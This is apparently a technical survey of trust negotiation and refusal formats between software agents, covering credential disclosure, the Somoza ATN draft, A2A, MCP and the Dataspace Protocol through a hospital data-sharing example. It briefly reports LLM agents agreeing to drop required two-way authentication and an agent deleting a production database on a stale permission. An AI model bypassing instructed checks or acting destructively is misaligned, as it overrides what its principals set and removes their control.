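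The definition covers agents whose replies follow fixed rules, although Winsborough and Li outline an extension to replies that involve chance. An agent that uses a language model to write its replies would have trouble meeting either version, because a slightly more evasive tone when it holds the credential could reveal that it has it.

### Breaking deadlocks and hiding policies

Cryptography can resolve some deadlocks. *Automated Trust Negotiation Using Cryptographic Credentials* (Li, Li and Winsborough) describes two CIA agents, Alice and Bob, who each reveal their employer only to other CIA agents. Bob puts his credential in an encrypted envelope that only someone with a CIA credential can open. Alice opens it, sees that Bob qualifies and shows him hers. If Bob had no credential, he would send an envelope of random data, and an outsider couldn't tell it from a real one.

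The hospital could send its audit certificate in the same way, but some versions of the method require the institute to state what its credential contains, and others require the hospital to guess those contents. The institute wants to hide its list of projects, so it would need a credential that stores the list in concealed form.

This method can't resolve some deadlocks. Suppose Alice admits to being a CIA agent only to agents of level 2 or above, and reveals her own level only to FBI agents. Bob has the same rules. Even if Alice opens Bob's envelope and finds that he qualifies, continuing would show him that her level is at least 2. His FBI credential would entitle him to know that, but she can't safely ask for the credential because the request would suggest that she is in the CIA.

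Other techniques let an agent prove a fact without showing the details, for example that someone is over 21 without giving their date of birth. Li and colleagues point out that this can complicate audits, because the recipient of some of these proofs can't use the record to convince anyone else. The hospital would then know that the institute was accredited but couldn't prove it to an auditor later.

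Frikken, Li and Atallah (2006), in *Trust Negotiation with Hidden Credentials, Hidden Policies, and Policy Cycles*, went further and hid both sides' credentials and policies. Their "reverse eager" strategy starts by treating every credential as usable. In each round it removes any credential whose policy isn't met by the other side's usable credentials. In the deadlocked example, the accreditation and the audit certificate each require the other. Both start out usable, so neither is removed and the institute gets access to the scans. If the hospital had no audit certificate, the accreditation would be removed in the first round and the institute would not get access.

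Neither side may see these intermediate results. For each of its credentials, an agent generates two random numbers, one meaning "usable" and the other "not usable". The other agent receives one of the two numbers but doesn't know what it means, and the credential's owner doesn't know which number the other agent received.

The number of rounds equals the smaller of the two sides' credential counts, n. The amount of communication grows in proportion to

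n × ρ × (m₁ + m₂) × (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of credentials on each side, and m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of different credentials that each side's policies mention. The security parameter ρ is larger for stronger encryption. If all four counts double, communication grows eightfold.

Stopping early would save work but leak information. If a negotiation ended after five rounds, each side could deduce that the other had failed to satisfy the policies of at least four of its credentials. Always running a smaller, fixed number of rounds avoids that leak but can wrongly grant access, because credentials that later rounds would have ruled out still count as usable.

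The final yes or no also reveals information about the requester. A responder could secretly require top-secret clearance and learn from a yes that the requester has it. Disclosure policies let the requester limit who can learn this, but can't prevent it altogether. Hidden policies also hinder honest requesters, since a bare "no" gives them little to act on.

### From early prototypes to language-model agents

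Winsborough and colleagues built the first prototype, which used only the eager strategy. One program ran in front of an ordinary web browser and another in front of a web server, and the two negotiated. A successful negotiation took 8 to 14 seconds on a 400 MHz desktop computer, mostly because checking the credentials was slow. The prototype couldn't yet verify that the sender of a credential was its owner, so a copied credential would have worked.

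Other researchers designed the TrustBuilder architecture and an extension that would add trust negotiation to TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. The web went on using TLS without negotiation. In ordinary TLS, the server sends its certificate before receiving any credentials from the client. This works for an online shop, whose certificate is public, but would not protect the hospital's audit certificate.

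Research on agents in 2025 and 2026 uses digital credentials but draws much less on older work about when to disclose them. *InterSAGE*'s "Trust Negotiation" layer covers delegation, access control and a procedure in which two agents prove their identities by signing each other's challenges. This proof doesn't determine which agent should show a sensitive credential first. *Beyond DNS* (2025) proposes an index of agents whose credentials are included in signed descriptions. Clients decide which issuers to accept and can require, for example, two independent audits. This design suits credentials that an agent is willing to make public.

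An individual Internet-Draft hosted by the IETF (2026), the internet's main standards body, argues that existing agent protocols lack a consistent way to handle credentials across organisations. Another, *Agent Trust Negotiation* (Somoza, 2026), has a prototype and shares the initials ATN with the older field, but deals with agreeing the scope of a session.

*AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the older work. Its prototype had two domains, each with its own agents and credential issuer. Agents from different domains showed each other credentials over A2A. Ordinary code created and checked the signatures, but the language models decided what to do next, following instructions in their prompts.

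The results varied widely. With GPT-4.1, nearly all the cross-domain exchanges succeeded, but each model had only ten runs. The same model often failed to complete a similar procedure inside one of the domains. Some agents forgot data they had already received, or waited indefinitely for more. Others left out a field or misspelled an attribute when passing a credential on, which invalidated its signature. In one run, an agent failed to authenticate itself, and the two agents agreed that one-way authentication was enough, although their instructions required it in both directions.

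An eager or parsimonious agent running as ordinary code would not have made that concession. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues plan to have ordinary code pass credentials along while the model decides, under privacy policies, whether to share them. They cite none of the earlier trust negotiation papers, which address exactly that decision. Because models apply access rules unreliably, ordinary code should probably check the disclosure policies too, and leave to the model only the claims that need interpreting, such as a reference written in plain language.

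## Negotiating a narrower scope of access

The hospital will release at most 4,200 scans for at most 12 months, but the institute has limits too. Suppose its researchers need at least 4,000 scans for at least 12 months. If n is the number of scans and t is the retention period in months, the limits are:

Hospital: n ≤ 4,200 and t ≤ 12

Institute: n ≥ 4,000 and t ≥ 12

Any deal for 12 months and between 4,000 and 4,200 scans would satisfy both sides. The agents might not know each other's limits, so they need a procedure for finding such a deal or discovering that none exists.

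### A handshake with at most two counters

Somoza's Agent Trust Negotiation draft proposes one. Each agent has three signed documents: a capability manifest that lists what it is willing to do and within what limits, a delegation chain that shows who authorised it, and a statement about its software and model. Two agents then exchange four messages:

1. **Hello.** The requester sends references to its documents, the names of the capabilities it wants, a duration and a purpose.
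2. **Offer.** The responder checks the documents, works out which terms both manifests allow, and sends them with its own documents.
3. **Accept or counter.** The requester accepts the terms or sends a revised request.
4. **Receipt.** The responder signs a record of the agreed terms, and the requester countersigns it.

Without a counteroffer, the handshake takes two round trips. The draft allows at most two counteroffers and four round trips, all within 30 seconds, which is too short for a hospital official to consider a counteroffer. Instead, the agents can agree on terms immediately, with the condition that the official must approve them before anyone uses the access.

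The draft doesn't make clear how a counter would work. The hello lists the capabilities but not their limits, which the responder looks up in the manifest, so the institute might have to sign a new manifest just to propose 18 months instead of 24. Somoza gives an example of each of the four main messages but not of a counter, and his prototype's list of messages doesn't include one.

The draft is one person's proposal, and Somoza says the prototype is not ready for production and has not been audited for security. The May 2026 version expired on 30 November 2026, apparently without a successor.

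### How the draft calculates an offer

The responder compares the two manifests term by term under fixed rules, so any two programs that follow the rules should get the same result from the same manifests. In Somoza's worked example, one agent asks another for permission to read data.

| Term | Requester | Responder | Result | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Read, list, search | Read, list | Read, list | Keep what both lists contain |
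| Data | Public and internal | Public | Public | Keep the overlap |
| Requests per minute | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | Take the lower number |
| Regions for the data | US, EU, Asia-Pacific | US, EU | US, EU | Keep what both lists contain |
| Effect | Read only | Read only | Read only | Take the more restrictive value |
| Calls to outside services | Listed ones only | Forbidden | Forbidden | Take the more restrictive value |
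| Maximum cost | $1.00 | $0.50 | $0.50 | Take the lower number |

The negotiated result includes only the actions, data and regions that both sides list, but it includes every precondition that either side sets. If the two lists of actions, data or regions have nothing in common, the agents drop the whole capability. They also drop it if either side has declared that it refuses that kind of action, even if the other terms match.

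For the terms in the table, the result never exceeds what either side listed. This protects the responder, but the requester loses nothing by asking for too much. If the responder allows 12 months, an institute that needs 12 gets them whether it asks for 12 or 60, but gets only 6 if it cautiously asks for 6. Agents therefore have a reason to ask for the most they could use, although good security practice is to ask for the least they need.

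The method also requires the hospital to reveal its limits. Somoza designed the manifests to be published, but many organisations keep their access rules confidential.

### What the calculation can't express

The draft gives agents no way to trade one term against another. Suppose the hospital would allow either 4,200 scans for 12 months or 1,000 scans for 24, and researchers running a long study would much prefer the second. A capability has only one limit per term. If the hospital lists 4,200 scans and 24 months, it offers more than it is willing to give. If it lists 4,200 and 12, the researchers never learn about the 24-month option. The hospital could list the two deals as separate capabilities, but the rules wouldn't stop a requester from claiming both.

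The draft also provides no way to state a minimum. If the institute needed 18 months, the calculation would still produce an offer of 12, and the institute's agent would have to recognise that the offer was useless.

Taking the lower number can also be the less cautious choice. Suppose the hospital released only statistics about groups of at least 20 patients, and the institute's manifest set the minimum at 10. The lower number would protect patients less. The rule works for the numeric terms Somoza defines because they are all upper limits, but a new kind of term may need a new rule.

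The hospital's retention limit is one such addition. The standard field for stored data has three values: keep no data, keep it for the session, or keep it for longer. An agent that keeps data for longer must state its retention policy in its schema, the document that defines the capability. But two capabilities match only if they refer to exactly the same schema. If the institute's schema gave 24 months and the hospital's gave 12, the agents would drop the capability instead of settling on 12. A common schema with a separate field for months would solve this, but the two organisations would have to adopt it beforehand.

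Combined preconditions can be impossible to meet. The hospital might require the institute's official to approve the transfer first, while the institute requires the hospital's official to go first. Each demand is reasonable by itself, but together they create a deadlock, as when two credentials each depend on the other. The draft has no rule for detecting this, so the agents could end up with a signed receipt for access that nobody can use.

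### Trading one kind of access for another

*On the Negotiation of Access Control Policies* (Gligor, Khurana and colleagues, 2002) uses game theory to study how organisations could agree on what to share. In one example, two airlines can trade three types of route. Each wants to serve the most valuable markets it can, and each market requires a certain number of routes. Both airlines have enough routes between the US and Europe, so only the other two types matter.

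| Market | Value | Europe–Asia routes needed | US–Asia routes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (airline 1) | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| B (airline 1) | 80 | 10 | 6 |
| C (airline 1) | 95 | 11 | 4 |
| D (airline 2) | 120 | 10 | 7 |
| E (airline 2) | 90 | 8 | 5 |
| F (airline 2) | 45 | 7 | 4 |

Airline 1 has 20 Europe–Asia routes and 11 US–Asia routes. On its own, it does best by serving A and B, worth 180, because A and C would take 21 Europe–Asia routes. Airline 2 has 19 Europe–Asia routes and 11 US–Asia routes. It can serve D and F, worth 165, but is one US–Asia route short of serving D and E.

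If airline 1 trades one US–Asia route for one Europe–Asia route, it can serve A and C for 195, and airline 2 can serve D and E for 210. (The paper prints "D and F" here, but only D and E add up to 210.) The draft's calculation cannot produce this deal because it only narrows what each side has listed, while this deal requires each airline to give up something to gain something else.

Gligor and colleagues identify this deal as the nucleolus, a concept from game theory. They measure each party's dissatisfaction by comparing what it gets from a deal with what it could get alone. The nucleolus is the deal that minimizes the greatest dissatisfaction. It is also stable, meaning no party can gain by breaking it. If airline 1 had instead promised two US–Asia routes for one Europe–Asia route, both airlines would have earned the same profits, but airline 1 could have withheld the second route without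 hurting airline 2 enough to provoke a response.

The airlines own the routes they trade. The hospital could relax its 12-month limit in a negotiation if someone there has the authority to do so, but it couldn't trade away the patients' consents. An agent that negotiates access needs information on which of its limits are negotiable, and a table of values doesn't contain it.

The outcome can also depend on who proposes first. In another example, three airlines want to pool six types of route while sharing as few routes as possible. Either of two airlines could supply one of the types by sharing five routes, so whichever proposes first suggests that the other supply it. The draft avoids this problem because its result doesn't depend on who makes the offer.

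Bargaining becomes harder when the parties hide their limits. In a third example, airline 2 won't share route 6 and airline 3 won't share route 11, but neither can reveal its restriction.

1. Airline 3 proposes that airline 1 share route 2, airline 2 share routes 5 and 6, and airline 3 itself share 9 and 10.
2. Airline 2 rejects this. It proposes to share 4 and 5 instead, and asks airline 3 for 10 and 11.
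3. Airline 3 rejects that, accepts 4 and 5, and goes back to sharing 9 and 10. Everyone agrees.

By then the others can guess both secrets, because each airline replaced exactly the route it was protecting. Counteroffers can therefore leak a policy, much as requests for credentials can.

Here each airline works down a ranked list of acceptable deals. Gligor and colleagues argue that rankings aren't enough, citing a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. The theorem shows that no general method of merging the parties' rankings can be efficient, give no single party control, and compare two deals without being influenced by a third. They conclude that each party must also put a number on how strongly it prefers one deal to another. But a party can still misreport these numbers. The hospital's agent could exaggerate how bad an extra month would be for it, just as Alice could misstate her preferences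 to Such and Criado's mediator.

When limits are hidden, the researchers suspect, but have not proved, that the best strategy is to open with an offer, concede if the others seem willing to compromise, and otherwise leave the negotiation.

They also suggest negotiating the rules themselves where these differ. For example, one airline might admit outside travel agents who show a digitally signed proof of their job title, while another accepts an ordinary company ID. The airlines could both adopt one of these rules or accept credentials from a trusted third party. Agents that follow Somoza's draft would instead drop a capability that the two sides define differently.

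### How long to wait for offers

If the institute asked several hospitals at once, its agent would have to decide when to stop waiting for a better offer. *LLM-X* (Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan, 2026) describes a message exchange for personal agents in which an initiator collects offers from contractors, as in Smith's Contract Net. The researchers tested the exchange with 5, 9 and 12 contractors under three policies called Low, Medium and High.

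High, Medium and Low only determine when the initiator stops collecting offers, so they are not access policies. Under High, the initiator waits for every offer. The paper defines the other two inconsistently. In one place, the initiator takes the first valid offer under Low and waits for a limited number of replies under Medium. In another, it takes the first valid offer under Medium and may time out without a final response under Low.

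In two-hour runs with 12 contractors, Lorenzoni and colleagues measured an average delay per round of 8.35 milliseconds under the Medium policy and 6.00 under High, although they conclude that stricter policies increase delays. The policies may also have had little effect on what the initiator received. Medium produced 1,740 offers in 145 valid rounds and High produced 1,548 in 129, or 12 offers per round in both cases. The initiator issued 290 calls under Medium, twice the number of valid rounds, so the reported completion rate of 100% can't cover every call.

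The contractors were simple Python programs, not language models, which would usually take far longer than a few milliseconds to write an offer. In the two-minute runs under High, the initiator never accepted or rejected an offer. A 12-hour run with 12 contractors showed no significant increase in delays, which is decent evidence that the exchange can carry messages steadily, but it doesn't show how well agents bargain.

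### Negotiating whole offers

The Dataspace Protocol lets organisations publish data, negotiate agreements about its use and then transfer it. It is more mature than Somoza's draft. The Eclipse Dataspace Working Group's *Dataspace Protocol* (2025) is a stable release, and DIN, the German standards body, lists the protocol as a draft international standard in *Information technology* (2026).

The two sides exchange complete offers rather than calculating an overlap. The provider publishes a catalogue with terms written in ODRL, the language for permissions and duties described earlier. According to the International Data Spaces Association's *Contract Negotiation*, a consumer can request the data on those terms or on different ones. The provider can respond with a new offer, and the consumer can answer with a new request. The hospital could therefore propose 4,200 scans for 12 months and,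 if the institute objected, propose 1,000 scans for 24 months instead.

The protocol standardises the messages and leaves each decision to local software. In Dataloft's *Contract negotiation*, for example, the program that handles the messages queries a separate service at each step to determine whether to proceed. Each organisation can therefore bargain as it likes, but two agents may fail to reach a deal that both policies allow. The International Data Spaces Association's *Specification*, which covers an earlier version of the protocol, sets no limit on the number of rounds, so each side has to decide when to give up.

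Somoza's draft produces signed evidence of what the agents agreed but doesn't enforce it. For high-stakes uses such as payments, Somoza requires separate enforcement, for instance a program that checks every outgoing call against the agreed scope. Agreements have more practical force in the open-source software described in Eclipse EDC's *Documentation*, where an agreement works as a token that gives access to the data, and the provider can stop a transfer when the agreement expires.

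The core protocol does not include a procedure for cancelling an agreement early. In a discussion among its developers, Jim (2025) argued that cancellation depends on policies and legal conditions that vary greatly, and that an optional addition should handle it.

### The hospital's counteroffer

The institute and the hospital could use the Dataspace Protocol to reach a deal as follows.

| Message | State afterwards |
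|---|---|
| The institute requests 5,000 scans for 24 months | REQUESTED |
| The hospital offers 4,200 scans for 12 months | OFFERED |
| The institute accepts the offer | ACCEPTED |
| The hospital sends the complete agreement | AGREED |
| The institute confirms that the agreement is correct | VERIFIED |
| The hospital confirms it too and makes the scans available | FINALIZED |

Each state begins only once the other side has acknowledged the message. An agent that treated ACCEPTED as permission would try to collect the scans too early, because the hospital has not sent the agreement yet.

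Either side can move the negotiation to the seventh state, TERMINATED, at any point without giving a reason. An error message leaves the state unchanged, so a badly formatted offer needn't end the negotiation. Termination can result from a serious technical error or from one side's decision to stop, and without an explanation, the institute's agent can't tell whether to start again or look for another hospital.

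The institute's agent compares the offer with its own limits before accepting. It needs at least 4,000 scans for at least 12 months, so the offer of 4,200 scans for 12 months is enough. It could ask for 18 months first, but the hospital's agent would have to refuse unless someone had authorised it to relax the hospital's time limit.

Somoza's rules would lead to the same deal if both sides used a schema with a field for months and a rule that takes the lower number. The hospital would also need to label the 4,200 scans as a group, because the draft forbids personal data in manifests and receipts. Somoza advises against sessions of more than seven days between organisations. The institute could collect the scans in a short session but would keep them for much longer, so the 12-month limit would have to be a separate term that still applies after the session ends.

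Under either protocol, the terms should state whether the 12 months run from the agreement or from the transfer. The 800 scans without consent stay at the hospital. If some of those patients consent later, the institute can start a new negotiation for their scans.

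## What a refusal message contains

A structured refusal has machine-readable fields that show which request the responder refused, why, and what could change the answer. The hospital's agent could send the one below after the institute asks for 5,000 scans for 24 months. This illustration follows no existing standard.

```json
{
  "type": "refusal",
  "request": { "id": "req-2041", "digest": "sha256:7d1f..." },
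  "decided_by": "hospital/policy-gate",
  "grounds": ["retention_over_limit", "consent_missing"],
  "retry": "if_changed",
  "remedies": { "max_months": 12, "max_scans": 4200 },
  "valid_until": "2027-01-31",
  "log_entry": "log-88213",
  "signature": "..."
}
```

### What each field is for

The `request` field holds a number and a digest, a short code computed from the request's exact text. Suppose the institute sends a second request, for 12 months, while the refusal of the first is still on its way. Without this field, its agent could mistake the refusal for the answer to the second request and give up on scans that the hospital would have released. If the two sides later disagree about whether the hospital refused 24 months or 12, they can check the digest.

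The `decided_by` field names the party that refused and the component that made the decision. The hospital's policy gate, one of its officials or a patient's authorisation server could have blocked the transfer, and the institute would have to take an objection to a different place in each case. Knowing whether ordinary code or a language model decided also helps, because a model may answer the same request differently next time.

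The `grounds` field lists both problems, the retention limit and the missing consents. If it listed only the retention limit, the institute would send a new request for 5,000 scans for 12 months, and the hospital would have to refuse again.

The `retry` field shows whether the refusal is final. It needs more than a yes or no, because the hospital will never grant this request as worded but would grant a smaller one. Other values could mean that the institute should repeat the same request later or stop asking. Without this information, an agent may give up too early or keep sending an identical request.

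The `remedies` field lists the changes that would remove the grounds for refusal. Unlike a counteroffer, it does not commit the hospital to anything. The institute has to send a new request, which the hospital checks from the beginning.

After the `valid_until` date, the institute should no longer rely on the refusal. By then some of the 800 patients may have consented, or the hospital may have changed its limit. Without a date, an agent that keeps notes could treat an old refusal as a permanent ban. The institute still has to ask again after the date, because an expired refusal doesn't grant access.

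The signature prevents an intermediary from inventing a refusal or altering its grounds. It also lets the institute prove to others, such as its funder, that the hospital refused, but it doesn't prove that the stated grounds are true. The `log_entry` field points to a record that an outsider could check.

### Task states in A2A

A2A treats each piece of work as a task with a state. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that the project froze version 1.0 on 12 March 2026, with nine possible states. A requester can learn from four of them why it has not received what it asked for. The meanings below follow Google Cloud's reference manual for the protocol, *Package lf.a2a.v1*.

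| State | Meaning | Can the task continue? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rejected` | The agent has decided not to perform the task | No | The hospital won't allow 24 months |
| `failed` | The task ended with an error | No | The archive crashed during the transfer |
| `input-required` | The agent needs more input | Yes | The request states no retention period |
| `auth-required` | The agent needs authentication | Yes | The institute has not shown its accreditation |

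Like FIPA's vocabulary, these states separate a refusal from a technical failure. But `rejected` applies whether the agent can't do the task or won't. An agent may also reject a task after starting it, so the institute can't assume from a rejection that nothing has happened.

The status of an A2A task has only a state, an optional message and a time, so everything else has to go into the message. The message can contain structured data, but A2A defines no fields for the ground, the remedy or the expiry. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a post by AGNTCY, a project that offers an identity service for agents, gives an example of a paused task with the message "Restarting payments-api in production requires approval." The requester's agent has to interpret this sentence, which doesn't name anyone who could approve the restart.

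It can also be unclear what the agent has refused. AGNTCY points out that an A2A request has no field for the operation the requester wants, so the responder infers it from the text. The task ID shows which task ended, but the hospital's agent may have misunderstood what the institute's agent wanted. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the requester names the operation and the resources. This declaration could only narrow what the requester may do, because otherwise an agent could claim permissions it doesn't have. Nobody has registered this extension yet. Two agents could use the same mechanism to exchange the refusal fields above if both supported it.

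A rejection ends the task, and sending it another message causes an error, but A2A lets the requester start a new task in the same conversation and refer back to the old one. The institute could do this to ask for 4,200 scans for 12 months. If the hospital wants to bargain, `input-required` is more suitable because the task stays open, although A2A has no separate state for a counteroffer.

The `auth-required` state is broader than Google Cloud's definition suggests. According to AGNTCY, an agent can use the state when it lacks a token or when an action needs a person's approval. The requester must then obtain the authorisation. If the requester is working for another agent, it can pause its own task in the same way, and so on up the chain until the request for authorisation reaches someone who can decide.

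A2A doesn't define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. Agents must not treat the pause as permission, or assume that a credential obtained during the pause covers later messages in the same task. The state is a poor fit when the hospital is waiting for approval from its own official, because the institute can't obtain that approval. The hospital's agent could leave the task in the `working` state, but the institute's agent then couldn't tell a pending decision from a slow transfer.

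### HTTP codes and missing permissions in MCP

A2A and MCP can both run over HTTP, the web's basic protocol, whose status codes distinguish some kinds of refusal. Under the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a server returns 401 if the request has no valid token, 403 if the token doesn't give enough permission, and 400 if the authorisation request is malformed. The institute's agent needs a valid token after a 401, and resending the same request with the same token is unlikely to help after a 403.

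When a token lacks a permission (a "scope" in OAuth) that an operation needs, the 403 response should contain the error code `insufficient_scope`, the required scopes, and the address of a document about the server's authorisation. It can also include a description for humans. In one example, an agent tries to write a file and the response includes the scope `files:write`.

The agent can then start a step-up flow. It adds `files:write` to the scopes it requested earlier, such as `files:read`, and asks the authorisation server for a new token with both. If it requested only `files:write`, the new token might no longer let it read files. The server that refused should list every scope the operation needs in a single refusal. Otherwise the agent could obtain one permission, try again and be refused for lack of another, and its user might have to approve each step.

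This is the most useful remedy field among the formats compared here, because a program can act on it without interpreting a sentence. However, it only helps when more permission would resolve the refusal. If the hospital used `insufficient_scope` to refuse 24 months of retention, the institute's agent would try to obtain a permission that the hospital never grants.

The step-up flow also doesn't let a server ask the user to confirm an action before it runs, and MCP has no other standard way to do this. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, gives the example of an agent that tries to delete a production database using a permission its user granted three hours earlier. The token is valid and has the right scope, so the call goes through. OAuth has a separate response, `insufficient_user_authentication`, that a server can use to require a more recent login, but logging in again is not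 the same as approving a particular deletion.

Software between the server and the user can also hide the remedy, which leaves even a well-designed refusal of little use. *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a bug report by a user of the coding tool Cursor, describes an error about a missing permission. The tool showed neither the server's list of scopes nor a way to grant them, so the user had to log out and repeat the whole consent process. This is one user's report about one version of the tool.

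Under A2A's rules, a server should name the missing permission where it safely can, but must not reveal that a resource exists to a requester who isn't allowed to access it. It should therefore return the same "not found" answer whether the resource is missing or forbidden. If the institute asked for a named person's scan, a 403 could confirm that this person had been a patient at the hospital. A "not found" answer avoids this, but the institute's agent then can't tell a refusal from a mistyped patient number.

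### How the formats compare

FIPA's `refuse` act contains the refused action and the reason for refusing it. In FIPA's example, an agent refuses to reserve a ticket because there isn't enough money in the requester's account. A requesting program that can interpret this reason can add money and ask again. Formally, the act means that the action isn't feasible and that the agent hasn't done it and doesn't intend to. The act has no separate field for whether these conditions could change.

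AuthZEN, an OpenID Foundation standard, covers an earlier step, in which an enforcement point asks a decision point whether to allow a request. The response has a true-or-false `decision` field and an optional `context` object, which can hold reasons or other content that implementers choose. The standard's examples include one reason for the administrator and another for the user, which would let the hospital keep details for its own staff.

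An AuthZEN denial arrives with HTTP code 200 because the check itself worked. Failed checks return error codes, so the enforcement point can tell a denial from a technical failure. But AuthZEN has only two possible decisions, so it can't distinguish XACML's Deny from NotApplicable unless the decision point adds the difference to the context. The enforcement point may also lose information when it turns the result into an answer for the requester.

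| Field | FIPA `refuse` | A2A `rejected` | MCP `insufficient_scope` | AuthZEN denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The refused action | Task ID | Implied by the HTTP exchange | Implied by the HTTP exchange |
| Who decided | The sender | The responding agent | The server | The decision point |
| Ground | A statement | Optional message | A missing scope | Optional context |
| Whether it is final | No field | The task is over, but a new one may succeed | No field | No field |
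| What could change it | No field | Optional message | The scopes needed | Optional context |
| Expiry | No field | No field | No field | No field |
| Signature or log reference | No field | No field | No field | No field |

None of the four formats has a standard field for how long a refusal holds. A2A describes how a server can suggest when to try again, but only for system errors. An encrypted connection protects a refusal in transit but doesn't give the institute a signed copy to show anyone later. The formats also identify only the party that sends the answer. If a patient's authorisation server blocked the transfer, the refusal would look like the hospital's own decision unless the hospital's agent added an explanation.

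### Capacity, policy, ethics or no reason at all

When the reason for a refusal is given in free text, its form depends on the language model that wrote it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, classified how models justify refusals. They sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, and the models refused in 77% of cases. GPT-5.5 then labelled the responses. For 72 of the 77 refusals checked, it gave the same reason that two of the researchers had agreed on.

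| Ground | How the model justifies the refusal | Share of refusals | What it could look like at the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | It lacks the ability, the access or the tools | 1% | "I can't export this file format" |
| Policy | Its rules or guidelines don't allow it | 6% | "Our policy limits retention to 12 months" |
| Ethics | The request is harmful, improper or illegal | 70% | "This study would exploit patients" |
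| None (a bare refusal) | It gives no reason | 23% | "I can't help with that" |

The institute needs to know why the hospital's agent refused so that it can decide what to do next. If the agent lacks the ability to fulfil the request, another hospital may be able to help. If a policy forbids the request, the institute can change it or ask the people who set the policy for an exception. If the objection is ethical, the institute could explain its study better, but another credential would probably not help.

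Models differed greatly in the grounds they gave for refusing. Claude Opus 4.6 cited ethics in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o, an older model, gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. Two hospitals with identical rules could send very different explanations if their agents ran on different models. However, the prompts were harmful chat requests, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often each ground would appear between agents. An institute that asks for 24 months has done nothing wrong, and an agent that answered with a moral objection would insult it and fail to explain how to fix the request.

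The categories need some changes before agents can use them for access requests. A refusal that cites missing access falls under capacity, even if somebody chose to withhold that access. FIPA's `refuse` has the same problem. Illegality falls under ethics, so a refusal based on data protection law would share a category with a moral objection. The policy category refers to the model's own rules, such as its provider's safety guidelines, but the hospital's agent also has to apply the hospital's policy and the patients' choices. Narrower codes such as `retention_over_limit` and `consent_missing` avoid these ambiguities.

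With a machine-readable refusal, the requesting agent also doesn't have to infer that it was refused. In 10% of refusals, the model never directly said no. In 39%, it provided some other help instead, which an agent could mistake for what it asked for. For example, if the hospital's agent sent group statistics instead of scans, the institute's agent might record the request as fulfilled.

Li and colleagues looked at what a model did to judge whether it had refused, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then comply, or the reverse. For the same reason, a gate that blocked the transfer should fill in the refusal's fields itself. The model could add a plain-language explanation, but the institute's agent shouldn't have to rely on it.

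### Refusals declared in advance

An agent can also refuse before anyone asks. In Somoza's Agent Trust Negotiation draft, an individual proposal with only a prototype behind it, each agent's signed manifest contains a list called `refusals`. An entry has a category and a scope, such as `financial_transactions` with the scope `all`. The draft proposes seven initial categories:

| Category | What the agent refuses |
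|---|---|
| `financial_transactions` | Any movement of funds |
| `personal_data` | Processing personal identifiers |
| `weaponization` | Use in weapons systems |
| `mass_persuasion` | Generating content for mass distribution |
| `child_safety` | Content involving minors |
| `medical_advice` | Clinical recommendations |
| `legal_advice` | Legal recommendations that bind the parties |

The draft's own example also refuses `data_write`, which isn't one of the seven.

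Somoza argues that agents have a reason to advertise as many abilities as possible, and that declared refusals counteract this by making agents accountable. If an agent signs a manifest that rules out financial transactions and then makes a payment, it has created evidence against itself that others could use to revoke its authority, enforce a contract or complain to a regulator. Somoza accepts that the draft doesn't prevent the payment, and compares the system to checksums, which detect transmission errors without stopping them.

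The argument depends on separate proof that the payment took place, since the manifest shows only what the agent promised. The argument also gives agents a reason to promise little, because an agent with an empty list can't break any declarations. The draft calls refusals mandatory but sets no minimum. Other agents could decline to deal with such an agent until it declares certain refusals.

Declared refusals allow no exceptions, so they are unsuitable for most of the hospital's rules. Declaring `personal_data` would rule out identifiable scans even from patients who had consented. Taken literally, `child_safety` would exclude every child's scan. The 12-month limit fits none of the categories and belongs in the hospital's terms for sharing. The list is better suited to things the hospital would never do, such as contributing to a weapons system.

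The draft also doesn't define which capabilities fall under which category. If one program treated reading a scan as processing personal data and another didn't, the two would calculate different offers from the same manifests, despite the draft's fixed rules.

Unlike refusals in the other formats, declared refusals carry the agent's signature and expire with the manifest, which must have an end date. But they don't answer a particular request, and the draft is much less complete about refusals that do. It mentions a rejection message for agents that share no protocol version but defines no general set of fields for it. If the calculation removes one capability, the offer leaves it out, though the institute's agent could repeat the calculation from both manifests to find out why. Both sides sign a receipt only if they reach an agreement, so a failed negotiation leaves no jointly signed record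 of who refused what.

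## Giving reasons for a refusal: how they are found, what they reveal and how agents react

When a policy check ends in a permit, its steps also explain the result. For example, Alice may read a file because she is an employee and belongs to work group 23. A refusal leaves no such chain. Becker and Nanz (2007) point out in *The Role of Abduction in Declarative Authorization Policies* that a failed proof doesn't show which missing facts would have completed it. Usually, infinitely many sets of facts would, but only a few are useful to the requester. The hospital's agent therefore needs a separate method to fill in the grounds and remedies of a refusal.

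### Searching for the missing facts

Abduction works backwards from a desired result to the facts that would produce it. Koshutanski and Massacci, in *An Interactive Trust Management and Negotiation Scheme*, use it to find the credentials that a requester still has to show. Let P be the responder's policy plus the credentials it has already seen, r the request, and H the credentials it is willing to ask for. The search looks for a set E that meets four conditions:

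- E ⊆ H, so the responder asks only for credentials on its list.
- P ∪ E ⊨ r, meaning that the policy would permit the request once the requester had added E.
- P ∪ E is consistent, so E doesn't break another rule, such as a ban on one person holding two roles.
- No smaller set meets the first three conditions.

Suppose the hospital accepts institutes that have a joint research contract with it as well as accredited ones. Leaving the retention limit aside, it has two rules:

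`may_receive(Institute, Scan) if accredited(Institute) and consented(Scan)`

`may_receive(Institute, Scan) if partner(Institute) and consented(Scan)`

| Situation | Missing facts | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The patient consented; the institute has shown nothing | Accreditation, or a contract | Ask for one of them |
| The patient consented; the institute has shown its accreditation | None | Permit |
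| The patient has not consented; the institute has shown its accreditation | The patient's consent | Deny, because the institute can't supply it |

The last answer assumes that H contains only the institute's credentials. The search then finds no solution for the 800 scans that lack consent, so the hospital refuses access to them.

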